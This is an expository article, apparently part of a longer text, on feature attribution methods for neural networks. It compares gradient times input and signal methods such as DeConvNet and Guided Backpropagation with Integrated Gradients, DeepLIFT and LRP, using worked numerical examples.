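# Gradient times input and signal methods as comparison points for feature attribution

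## Attribution methods and the two meanings of "baseline"

Feature attribution techniques explain individual predictions of a machine-learning model, most often a neural network. An attribution gives each feature of an input (a pixel, a word, a letter in a DNA sequence) a score for how much it contributed to a chosen output. Developers use these scores to debug models, and doctors can use them to check which part of a scan led to a diagnosis. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods over the past decade or so. Gradient times input and a small group called signal methods are among the oldest and need some of the least computation, and papers that introduce new methods routinely use them for comparison.

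### The network, the chosen output and the gradient

A neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each unit $j$ in a layer multiplies the values $x_i$ from the layer below by learned weights, adds a learned constant (the bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function $f$:

$$z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\, x_i + b_j, \qquad x_j = f(z_j)$$

Here $f$ is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $f(z) = \max(0, z)$, which keeps positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

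A classifier ends with one score per class. A last step, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. An attribution method needs a single number to explain, and most methods in this area take the score of one class before the softmax. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give a reason. Suppose the score is $y = x_1 + x_2$ and the probability is a sigmoid of $y$ (the two-class version of the softmax), so that it starts at 0.5 when both features are zero. With $x_1 = 50$ and $x_2 = 0$ the probability is almost 1, and $x_1$ gets credit for the whole rise of 0.5. With both features at 100 the probability is still almost 1, so the two share that same 0.5 and $x_1$ gets 0.25, even though its push on the score has doubled. Attributing the score itself avoids this. (Practice isn't uniform: the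 original definition of Integrated Gradients, below, takes a function with values between 0 and 1.)

The gradient is the vector of partial derivatives of the chosen output with respect to each input feature. It measures local sensitivity, which is how fast the output would change if a feature moved slightly from its current value. A feature's local sensitivity can differ a lot from how much it contributed to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the example of a one-feature network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though only the feature could have raised the output from 0 to 1.

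### Function, signal and attribution

In *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) separate three questions a person might have about a prediction, using a linear model small enough to check by hand. The input has two features, $x = (y + \epsilon,\ \epsilon)$, where $y$ is the quantity of interest and $\epsilon$ is a nuisance. The weights $w = (1, -1)$ recover $y$, because subtracting the second feature from the first cancels the nuisance.

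- **Function:** how does the model extract its output? By applying the weights $(1, -1)$.
- **Signal:** what in the input caused the output? The part that varies with $y$, which is $(y, 0)$. The remainder, $(\epsilon, \epsilon)$, is the distractor.
- **Attribution:** how much did each feature contribute? Multiplying the weights by the signal, feature by feature, gives $(y, 0)$.

The second feature has as large a weight as the first but carries no information about $y$. Anyone who took the weights to show what the model had detected would be wrong about this feature. In a deep network all three answers are harder to obtain, because the gradient only approximates the function near one input, and the signal is unknown, so a method has to estimate it.

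| Question | Methods |
|---|---|
| Function | Gradient (also called the saliency map) |
| Signal | DeConvNet, Guided Backpropagation, PatternNet |
| Attribution | Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, Deep Taylor Decomposition, PatternAttribution |

*The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017), a companion paper, classifies gradient times input and Integrated Gradients as attribution methods. Neither paper classifies DeepLIFT, but it meets the companion paper's criterion for attribution, that the scores should add up to roughly the output. Gradient times input fits less well, since its scores add up that way only for some networks. SmoothGrad averages a method's results over noisy copies of the input, so it belongs in the same category as that method.

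Much of the literature ignores these distinctions and calls every method in the table an attribution method. This matters when someone criticizes a signal method because its scores don't sum to the required total. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, observed that DeConvNet was not designed to give its pixel values a defined meaning, beyond forming a pattern that people can interpret.

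### Four more elaborate methods

**Integrated Gradients**, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, compares the input $x$ with a second input $x'$, the reference point, which stands for the absence of whatever the model detects. A black image is the standard example. The attribution to feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

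The formula averages the partial derivative for feature $i$ along a straight line from the reference point to the input, then multiplies that average by the change in the feature. In the flat-function example above, with a reference point of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average is one half and the change is 2, so the feature gets a score of 1, which is the full rise in the function. In practice, a sum approximates the integral. It usually comes within 5% of the integral with 20 to 300 gradient evaluations, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000.

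**DeepLIFT**, from Shrikumar and colleagues, also uses a reference point but needs only one backward pass. It runs the network on the input and the reference and records the difference in each unit's activation. It then works back from the output using the Rescale rule, which replaces the derivative used in ordinary backpropagation with the ratio $\Delta y / \Delta x$ at each nonlinearity. An alternative rule, RevealCancel, handles positive and negative differences separately.

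**Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP)** starts from the output score, calls it relevance, and hands it down layer by layer so that the total stays the same. In the basic rule of Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, a unit $k$ with relevance $R_k$ passes to each unit $i$ below it a share in proportion to what $i$ sent up, where $a_i$ is the activation of $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the connecting weight:

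$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is defined as a set of constraints rather than a single algorithm, so two papers that both report "LRP" may have used different rules.

**Deep Taylor Decomposition** derives rules of this kind instead of postulating them. Ideally, Montavon and colleagues would approximate the whole network with a first-order Taylor expansion around a root point, a nearby input at which the output is zero. Finding such a point for a deep network is slow and sometimes impossible, so they expand each unit separately around its own root point and use the terms of the expansion to pass relevance down. The choice of root point determines the rule. PatternAttribution is a version that learns the root points from data.

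### Completeness and implementation invariance

Two properties come up constantly in arguments over these methods. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the output, or to its difference from the output at the reference point:

$$\sum_i A_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Integrated Gradients satisfies this property by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and users can use the property to check whether they took enough steps. The same property is called "summation-to-delta" in the DeepLIFT paper, "conservation" in work on LRP and "efficiency" in game theory. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows that DeepLIFT's guarantee fails in networks whose units multiply one another's values, as the gates of some recurrent networks do.

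Completeness alone is a weak requirement, because it rules out some bad attributions but allows many others. Montavon and colleagues point out that spreading the output evenly over all pixels, or assigning all of it to the first pixel, would satisfy completeness.

Implementation invariance requires that two networks which give the same output for every input also get the same attributions, however differently they compute that output. The gradient has this property automatically, and Integrated Gradients inherits it. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that DeepLIFT and LRP lack it, because the chain rule holds for derivatives but not in general for ratios of finite differences. Their counterexample is a pair of networks,

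$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big),$$

which agree everywhere. At the input $(3, 1)$, with a reference point of $(0, 0)$, both output 1. Integrated Gradients gives the two features $1.5$ and $-0.5$ in either network. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule gives $1.5$ and $-0.5$ in the first but $2$ and $-1$ in the second, and the basic LRP rule above does the same.

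By contrast, a recent survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), lists both DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule and LRP with its standard rules as implementation invariant. The arithmetic contradicts this for DeepLIFT. For LRP, the claim can be defended, depending on how the rule treats the bias. The LRP variant that Ancona and colleagues analyse includes the bias in the denominator of the sharing rule. With that change, both networks get $3$ and $-1$, the same scores as gradient times input, to which this variant reduces in ReLU networks. However, the scores no longer satisfy completeness, since they sum to 2 instead of 1.

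### Two meanings of "baseline"

The literature uses "baseline" for two unrelated things. One is a simple method that a new method should beat. Kindermans and colleagues use the word this way for an estimator that picks random directions. The other, used in writing on Integrated Gradients, is the input $x'$ in the formula. A paper can therefore report that Integrated Gradients with a black baseline beat the gradient-times-input baseline, which may confuse newcomers because the first baseline is an image and the second is an algorithm. From here on, *comparison method* means a simple method used as a yardstick, and *reference point* means the input $x'$. DeepLIFT's "reference" and Deep Taylor Decomposition's "root point" are also reference points, and methods that depend on such a point are *reference-point methods*.

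The choice of reference point matters because it determines which comparison the scores describe, so different reference points can give different valid scores. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. With $(0, 0)$ as the reference point, Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score of $1/2$. With $(1, 0)$, it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second feature differs from the reference point.

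The choice of a neutral reference point depends on the model, and opinions about it have shifted. Sundararajan and colleagues asked for an input with a score near zero and no signal in it. For text, they recommended replacing each word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model) with zeros, though they acknowledged that this isn't a valid input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) rejects zeros for ordinary language models, which never learned to treat them as missing information. The paper's own model was trained to fill in masked words, so it uses the embedding of the mask symbol, which the model did learn to treat that way. Zeros are still reasonable when researchers can check that they are neutral. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark of 14 transparent networks that look for patterns in molecules, uses an all-zero molecule after confirming that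 none of the networks detects a pattern in it. Other researchers avoid choosing a single reference point. *FRInGe* (2026) describes several such proposals, including Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many reference points, typically drawn from the data.

### Why anyone needs comparison methods

Researchers seldom know the correct attribution for a prediction. If they did, they could score each method against it and would have little need for comparison points. Kindermans and colleagues describe the problem as circular, because knowing the correct attribution would require full insight into how the model reached its decision, which is what the attribution was supposed to provide. Human judgement doesn't solve this. A person can draw a box around the bird in a photograph, but the model may have relied on the branch, in which case an attribution that highlights the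 branch is correct. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) concludes that a true attribution is generally ill-defined on real data, since it depends on whatever shortcuts the network learned.

A popular indirect test alters the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the class score falls. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the altered image may be unlike anything in the training data, so the score could fall for that reason alone. They found no empirical test that could separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or an artefact of the altered data, so they turned to axioms. The number of tests has grown anyway. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) cite a review that counted more than 400 evaluation metrics, which they take as a sign that there is no consensus about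 how to judge an explanation.

Their own remedy is artificial data in which the experimenter can cleanly remove one component, such as the wings of a drawn bird, and record how much the model's output changes. This gives a standard to score against, and *WOMBAT* pursues the same aim with networks whose workings are known. But the standard applies to the constructed cases, and a method that does well on drawn birds may still do badly on a large model trained on photographs or text.

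For most models of practical interest, then, we can only ask whether an elaborate method gives anything that a simpler one doesn't. Gradient times input needs a single backward pass, while Integrated Gradients needs dozens or hundreds. If the two produce nearly the same scores on a model, the extra computation added little there. Any difference still has to be explained, since it could come from the reference point or the treatment of biases as easily as from a better account of the model.

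## What gradient times input computes

Gradient times input scores each feature by multiplying its value by the partial derivative of the chosen output $F$ with respect to that feature:

$$A_i(x) = x_i\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

A colour image has three values per pixel, and people usually add the three products to get one score for the pixel. The sign of the score indicates whether the pixel counts for or against a class. In *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, Grabska-Barwińska (2020) trained a linear classifier without biases on handwritten digits. Nearly all the pixels of a 3 scored positive for the class "3", while most pixels of a 6 scored negative for the class "1".

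### An estimate of what happens at zero

The formula follows from a first-order Taylor expansion, which predicts how the output changes when the input moves by a small amount $\delta$:

$$F(x + \delta) \approx F(x) + \sum_i \delta_i\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

To set feature $i$ to zero and leave the others alone, take $\delta_i = -x_i$ and make every other $\delta$ zero. Writing $x_{[i \to 0]}$ for the altered input and rearranging gives

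$$F(x) - F(x_{[i \to 0]}) \approx x_i\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The score estimates how far the output would fall if the feature were set to zero. Setting all the features to zero at once gives $F(x) - F(0) \approx \sum_i A_i(x)$, so completeness holds approximately, with zero as the reference point.

Gradient times input has an implicit reference point, an input of all zeros, even though $x'$ does not appear in the formula. Shrikumar and colleagues point this out in the DeepLIFT paper. What zero means depends on how the data was prepared. A zero pixel is black if values run from 0 to 1, but an average colour if the mean was subtracted first. Zero is also a doubtful reference point for word embeddings, so *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) subtracts the centre of all the embeddings from each one before multiplying.

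A Taylor expansion is reliable for small changes, but setting a feature to zero is often a large one. The left-hand side can be computed exactly by setting one feature to zero, running the network again, and repeating this for each feature. Ancona and colleagues call this Occlusion-1. They show that it equals $x_i$ times the *average* partial derivative as the feature goes from zero to its current value, with the other features held fixed. Gradient times input replaces that average with the derivative at the current value, which changes the result little if the derivative is nearly constant over that range. On one small digit classifier with tanh units, gradient times input came closer to Occlusion-1 than the other gradient-based methods did.

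### Who introduced it

The name and the Taylor reading come from Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, an early version of the DeepLIFT work. They remarked in passing that multiplying the gradient by the input made saliency maps of images substantially better. They also compared DeepLIFT against this product, so gradient times input has been a comparison method from the start.

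Some papers on language models, including *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) and *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021), credit gradient times input to an earlier paper, *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas, 2014). Denil and colleagues trained a network to classify film reviews as positive or negative and wanted to extract the sentences that mattered most. They scored each word by the dot product of its embedding with the gradient for that embedding, which is gradient times input summed over the embedding's dimensions.

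Denil and colleagues derived the dot product differently. They represented each word by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the word's place in the dictionary and 0 everywhere else. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to that 1 is the dot product. They read it as a sensitivity, a measure of which words need to change least to affect the score most. They never mentioned setting a word to zero, but the two readings give the same number here because the value being multiplied is 1. They also differentiated a loss computed against an inverted label, where later users differentiate the class score, and they took the absolute value, which discards the sign. It is therefore fair to credit them with the arithmetic on text, but the signed score, its name and its interpretation as an effect of removal come from the 2016 paper.

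### Local and global attribution

Ancona and colleagues explain what the multiplication is for with a model of two investments. The capital after ten years is

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

and the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, which gives $115,000.

| | First investment | Second investment |
|---|---|---|
| Amount invested | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Gradient | 1.05 | 10 |
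| Gradient times input | $105,000 | $10,000 |

(The paper prints the last figure as $1,000, which is a slip, since the two contributions have to add up to $115,000.)

The gradient ranks the second investment first, and gradient times input ranks it last. Both rankings are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. The gradient shows where to invest one more dollar, because a dollar in the second investment returns almost ten times as much as a dollar in the first. The products show where the $115,000 came from, and most of it came from the first investment. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a *local* attribution, which describes how the output responds to tiny changes around the actual input. A *global* attribution describes the effect of a feature's presence relative to a reference point. Local attributions are suited to building adversarial examples, which are inputs altered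 very slightly to make a model fail. People usually want global attributions when they are explaining a prediction.

These words can be confusing because in much of the literature a "local" explanation covers a single prediction and a "global" one covers the whole model. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* calls gradient times input local in this sense, although it is global in the sense of Ancona and colleagues. *The elephant in the interpretability room* avoids this confusion by calling their two kinds sensitivity and saliency.

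Ancona and colleagues also write that local and global attribution converge only when the model is linear. This is puzzling because the two rank the features in opposite orders in their own linear example. They probably mean that in a linear model, multiplying the gradient by the input is enough to get the global attribution. In a nonlinear network, the gradient at one point doesn't determine how the output changes between zero and that point.

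*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) proves that, in general, no single set of scores can do both jobs. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is linear within each. The paper's local requirement is that the scores stay the same throughout a region. Its global requirement is that the scores, together with the input, suffice to recover the output. The two conflict because specifying a linear function of $D$ features takes $D + 1$ numbers, the $D$ weights and an intercept, and an attribution has only $D$ scores.

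They illustrate the conflict with a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. At $(1.5, 1.5)$, $(2, 2)$ and $(4, 4)$, the output is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$. Integrated Gradients from $(0, 0)$ gives scores of $(2.5, 3.5)$, $(4, 4)$ and $(10, 6)$, so $x_2$ ranks higher at the first point, the features tie at the second, and $x_1$ ranks higher at the third. Gradient times input gives $(4.5, 1.5)$, $(6, 2)$ and $(12, 4)$, which ranks $x_1$ higher at all three points. Its scores add up to the output here only because neither of the function's two formulas has an intercept.

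### The bias terms

Gradient times input leaves out the part of the output that comes from intercepts, but it accounts for the whole output in a ReLU network without biases. Every step in such a network either multiplies by weights or applies a ReLU, and both scale with the input, so $F(kx) = kF(x)$ for any positive $k$. If the input grows by a tiny fraction $\epsilon$, the output therefore grows by $\epsilon F(x)$. By the first-order Taylor expansion, the output grows by $\epsilon \sum_i x_i\, \partial F / \partial x_i$. The two must be equal, so the scores sum exactly to the output.

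Real networks mostly have biases. Srinivas and Fleuret handle them by treating each bias $b_n$ as the weight on an extra input whose value is always 1, a device that Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation of neural networks*, had also used. The enlarged network has no biases left, so the argument above applies to it and gives

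$$F(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} + \sum_n b_n\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial b_n}$$

Gradient times input reports the first sum and drops the second.

This would be harmless in a linear model, where the second sum is the same for every input. In a deep network, each bias is weighted by a derivative that depends on which units are active, so the second sum changes from input to input. Some biases are also easy to overlook because they are implicit. Batch normalisation layers add an implicit bias when they subtract a running average from each unit and rescale the result. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that in practical networks these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones. Smooth nonlinearities such as tanh add more, because the tangent at the current point generally doesn't pass through the origin.

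The second sum can be large in practice. Grabska-Barwińska fed a photograph of a gazelle to ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier with batch normalisation. The class score was 18.3. The gradient-times-input sum and the equivalent sums at hidden layers were far from this score, and many were negative. After she removed the biases and retrained the network, every layer's sum equalled the new class score of 20.2, as the theory requires.

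Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, trained three classifiers with and without biases on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs. They then compared gradient times input with Integrated Gradients from a zero reference point. Without biases, the two methods should agree exactly.

| Network | Difference between the methods, with biases | Without biases | Top-5 accuracy, with biases | Without biases |
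|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.0% | 1.2% | 79.21% | 78.54% |
| VGG16 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 90.44% | 90.25% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.8% | 0.0% | 92.56% | 91.12% |

(Top-5 accuracy is how often the right class is among the network's five best guesses. The small differences left in the third column come from approximating the integral.)

So the two methods give very different scores with biases and virtually identical scores without them. Networks trained without biases lose at most about 1.4 points of accuracy, but deleting the biases from a finished network can be much worse. In Grabska-Barwińska's survey of more than 20 ImageNet classifiers, deletion destroyed the performance of most of the modern ones, all of which used batch normalisation. Of the six networks without batch normalisation, five lost less than 1%. Shrinking the biases gradually while retraining preserved over 99% of ResNet-50's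 performance. Hesse and colleagues advise checking each model first, and point out that a network without biases must output zero for an input of zeros, which won't suit every task.

Removing the biases does not necessarily make explanations better. Grabska-Barwińska tested this on ResNet-50 by removing the least important pixels first and recording how much of the image could go before the classification changed. The signed attribution maps became more accurate without biases, but the best maps obtainable from the network did not improve, and she concluded that completeness isn't essential for interpretability. I would limit that conclusion to rankings of pixels, because the test uses only the order of the attributions and doesn't measure whether they add up correctly. Anyone who wants to know how much of the network's output came from one feature still needs the sum to be right.

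### Three failures in numbers

With the decomposition, we can trace the missing credit in functions of one feature. The last column of the table gives the true effect of setting the feature to zero, which the score is supposed to estimate.

| Function | $x$ | Output | Gradient times input | Bias terms | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
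| $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$ | 9.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$ | 10.01 | 0.01 | 10.01 | −10 | 0.01 |
| $1 - x$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

**Saturation.** The first function is the earlier example network, whose gradient is zero at $x = 2$. Gradient times input is therefore also zero, so the feature gets no credit and the outer bias gets the whole output of 1. Srinivas and Fleuret defend this result because crediting the biases accounts for the output without requiring a reference point. But the attributions add up to the output only when the bias terms are included. Plain gradient times input leaves them out and gives the only feature a score of zero.

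When two features saturate the output, even the exact effect of removing each one can be zero. The DeepLIFT paper uses a network equivalent to $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$, with both features at 1. Setting either feature to zero leaves the output at 1, because the other is enough to keep it there. Occlusion-1, like gradient times input, therefore gives both features a score of zero, even though setting both to zero lowers the output to 0. A better approximation wouldn't fix this, because the problem comes from removing features one at a time. Integrated Gradients, which moves both features together from $(0, 0)$, gives each a score of 0.5.

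**Thresholds.** The second function is zero until $x$ passes 10. At $x = 10.01$ the output is 0.01, but gradient times input gives the feature a score of 10.01 and the bias a score of −10. The feature's score is about a thousand times its true effect, and it jumps from 0 to about 10 as $x$ moves from 9.99 to 10.01, even though the output hardly changes. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, with a reference point of zero, both give the feature 0.01.

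**Features at zero.** A feature whose value is zero always scores zero, however strongly the model responds to it, because the gradient is multiplied by that value. The last row of the table is a crude detector of dark pixels, where 0 means black. Its output is highest for a black pixel, but that pixel scores zero. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, where the map will never highlight the ball.

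The score in that last row is technically correct, because setting a black pixel to black changes nothing, but the assumption that zero means absence is wrong. Integrated Gradients with a black reference point has the same problem. It matters even when black really is the background, as in images of handwritten digits. Kindermans and colleagues found that the plain gradient marked the gap at the top of a 4 as important, which makes sense because closing the gap would turn the 4 into a 9. The pixels in a clean gap are all zero, so gradient times input gives them a score of zero.

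### The case for multiplying by the input

The best argument for multiplying the gradient by the input is an analogy with linear models. Sundararajan and colleagues note that practitioners already debug linear models by looking at each coefficient times its feature value, and the gradient is the natural counterpart of the coefficients in a deep network. The product also reflects the sign and strength of the input, which the gradient alone does not. Ancona and colleagues argue that the multiplication makes an attribution global. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT also multiply, by the feature's difference from the reference point, so any objection to multiplication itself applies to them too.

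The original reason for multiplying by the input, that the maps look sharper, is much weaker. Smilkov and colleagues say it's unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the photograph itself. An edge between black and white in the image can produce an edge in the map even where the gradient has none. But they accept the argument from linear models, so they published their maps both with and without the multiplication.

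Two experiments support the complaint. Kindermans and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and added increasing amounts of random noise to the images. On clean digits, an LRP rule equivalent to gradient times input gave very crisp maps, which they attributed partly to the background pixels being zero. As the noise increased, these maps got worse, while the plain gradient stayed fairly stable. In Grabska-Barwińska's pixel-removal test on VGG-16, gradient times input identified the relevant pixels less accurately than the absolute value of the gradient did. However, this test used absolute values for both methods, so it discarded the sign, which is part of what multiplying by the input is meant to add.

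## DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation

The early signal methods change the backward pass instead of multiplying the gradient by the input, and they were designed for a different purpose. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted to see what the units inside an image classifier respond to. Their method, DeConvNet, maps the activity of one unit back to the pattern of pixels that caused it.

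DeConvNet and guided backpropagation were developed for convolutional networks. Each unit in a convolutional layer takes input from only a small patch of the layer below. The units that share one set of weights (a filter) form a grid covering the image (a feature map). Max-pooling layers shrink these grids by keeping only the largest value in each small region.

DeConvNet runs the network on an image, picks one activation and sets all the others in that layer to zero. It then repeats three steps, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels:

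1. **Unpool:** put each value back where the maximum was. The forward pass has to record these positions, which are called switches.
2. **Rectify:** set negative values to zero. Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that activations after a ReLU are never negative, so a valid reconstruction of them shouldn't be either.
3. **Filter:** apply the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

One feature map responded strongly to photographs that seemed to have little in common, and DeConvNet showed that the map was responding to the grass in the background. DeConvNet pictures of an earlier network revealed artefacts in its second layer, which Zeiler and Fergus traced to filters that moved across the image four pixels at a time. Using smaller filters and a step of two pixels made the classifier more accurate.

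"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" also checked DeConvNet's pictures by sliding a grey square over three test images. A feature map's activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region shown in its DeConvNet picture. This is decent evidence that the pictures show the right place, but weaker evidence that they show the right pattern, because the square hides everything in the region at once. The test also showed why a signal for one unit isn't an attribution for the prediction. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded to the lettering, but the class score depended most on the wheel.

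### Three rules for one ReLU

DeConvNet is very close to the gradient. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) showed that applying the flipped filters is equivalent to backpropagating through a convolutional layer, and that using the switches is equivalent to backpropagating through max-pooling. The two methods differ only at the ReLU.

Guided Backpropagation came from a network on which DeConvNet failed. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, had trained a classifier without max-pooling, so there were no switches, and DeConvNet produced no recognisable structure for the higher layers. They fixed this by combining DeConvNet's rule with the gradient's. Let $z$ be the input to a ReLU on the forward pass and $R$ the value that arrives from above on the backward pass. The value that continues downwards is

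$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Gradient:} \quad & R \ \text{ if } z > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0\\
\text{DeConvNet:} \quad & R \ \text{ if } R > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0\\
\text{Guided Backpropagation:} \quad & R \ \text{ if } z > 0 \text{ and } R > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0
\end{aligned}
$$

A negative $R$ means the unit lowers the activation under study, and Springenberg and colleagues wanted to see only what raises it. They acknowledge that neither DeConvNet nor Guided Backpropagation computes a true gradient.

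A network with four hidden units covers all the combinations of signs:

$$F(x_1, x_2) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2)$$

At the input $(2, 1)$ the output is 4. If the backward pass starts with 1 at the output, each ReLU receives the coefficient in front of it.

| Unit | $z$ | $R$ | Gradient | DeConvNet | Guided Backpropagation |
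|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ | 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ | −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2)$ | −3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Result for $(x_1, x_2)$** | | | $(3, -2)$ | $(1, 2)$ | $(3, 0)$ |

The bottom row is the sum of the values, each multiplied by the weights inside its ReLU. For DeConvNet this is $3 \times (1, 0) + 2 \times (-1, 1) = (1, 2)$.

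The three methods disagree about the second feature. Its gradient is negative, which matches its effect, since setting the feature to zero would raise the output from 4 to 6. DeConvNet gives it a positive value, which comes entirely from an inactive unit. Guided Backpropagation gives it zero.

### Linear models

A linear model has no ReLUs, so the methods' different ReLU rules never apply, and the gradient, DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation all return the weight vector. Kindermans and colleagues argue from this that neither DeConvNet nor Guided Backpropagation is guaranteed to show the signal. In their two-feature model, with $x = (y + \epsilon,\ \epsilon)$, both methods return $(1, -1)$, but the signal lies along $(1, 0)$.

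The weights also depend on the distractor. Suppose the distractor enters the second feature at double strength, so that $x = (y + \epsilon,\ 2\epsilon)$. The weights that recover $y$ are now $(1, -\tfrac{1}{2})$, so both methods produce a different visualization although the signal is unchanged. When the only noise in the data is unstructured, the weights have no distractor to cancel, so they point along the signal. Guided Backpropagation and DeConvNet in effect assume that this holds for every unit in a deep network, whereas PatternNet learns the signal's direction from data.

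### Lost evidence

Shrikumar and colleagues point out that both signal methods can miss inputs that lower the output, because they discard negative values during the backward pass. The second feature in the table is an example.

The rule can also discard evidence in favour of the output. In the saturating network from the DeepLIFT paper, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$, the value passed back to the ReLU is −1, so both signal methods block it and assign zero to both features. This happens even at $(0.25, 0.25)$, where the network isn't saturated and the gradient is 1 for each feature. The features raise the output by reducing the activation of a unit that lowers it, and neither method can show that kind of influence.

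This is a problem even for someone who only wants to know what excites a unit. It also affects Guided Grad-CAM, a popular method that multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a coarse map of the regions relevant to a class, because any pixel that Guided Backpropagation sets to zero stays at zero.

### Why the pictures look crisp

On a photograph of a tabby cat, the plain gradient of a trained VGG-16 classifier looks like noise, while DeConvNet and guided backpropagation both produce a clean picture of the cat. The linear analysis can't explain this difference, since all three methods are identical in a linear model. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) noticed that the clean pictures barely change when the user picks a different class to explain. They argue that both methods partly reconstruct the input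 image.

Their proof starts with a network that has learned nothing. It has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a layer of class scores, and every weight is an independent random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. Consider one image patch $y$. Let $w_i$ be filter $i$ and $v_i$ the weight from that filter's unit to the chosen class score. Up to scaling, Guided Backpropagation returns

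$$\sum_i \max(0, v_i)\; \mathbb{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0]\; w_i$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This condition comes from the forward pass, and it keeps only the filters that point roughly the same way as the patch. Their components in other directions average out, which leaves the direction of the patch itself:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}[w \cdot y > 0]\; w\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

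The backward rule introduces the factor $\max(0, v_i)$, which is never negative, so the contributions of the remaining filters add up instead of cancelling. With enough filters, the sum is close to a multiple of $y$, and the patches together reconstruct the image. The sum depends on the class only through the $v_i$, and for random weights the average of $\max(0, v_i)$ is the same for every class.

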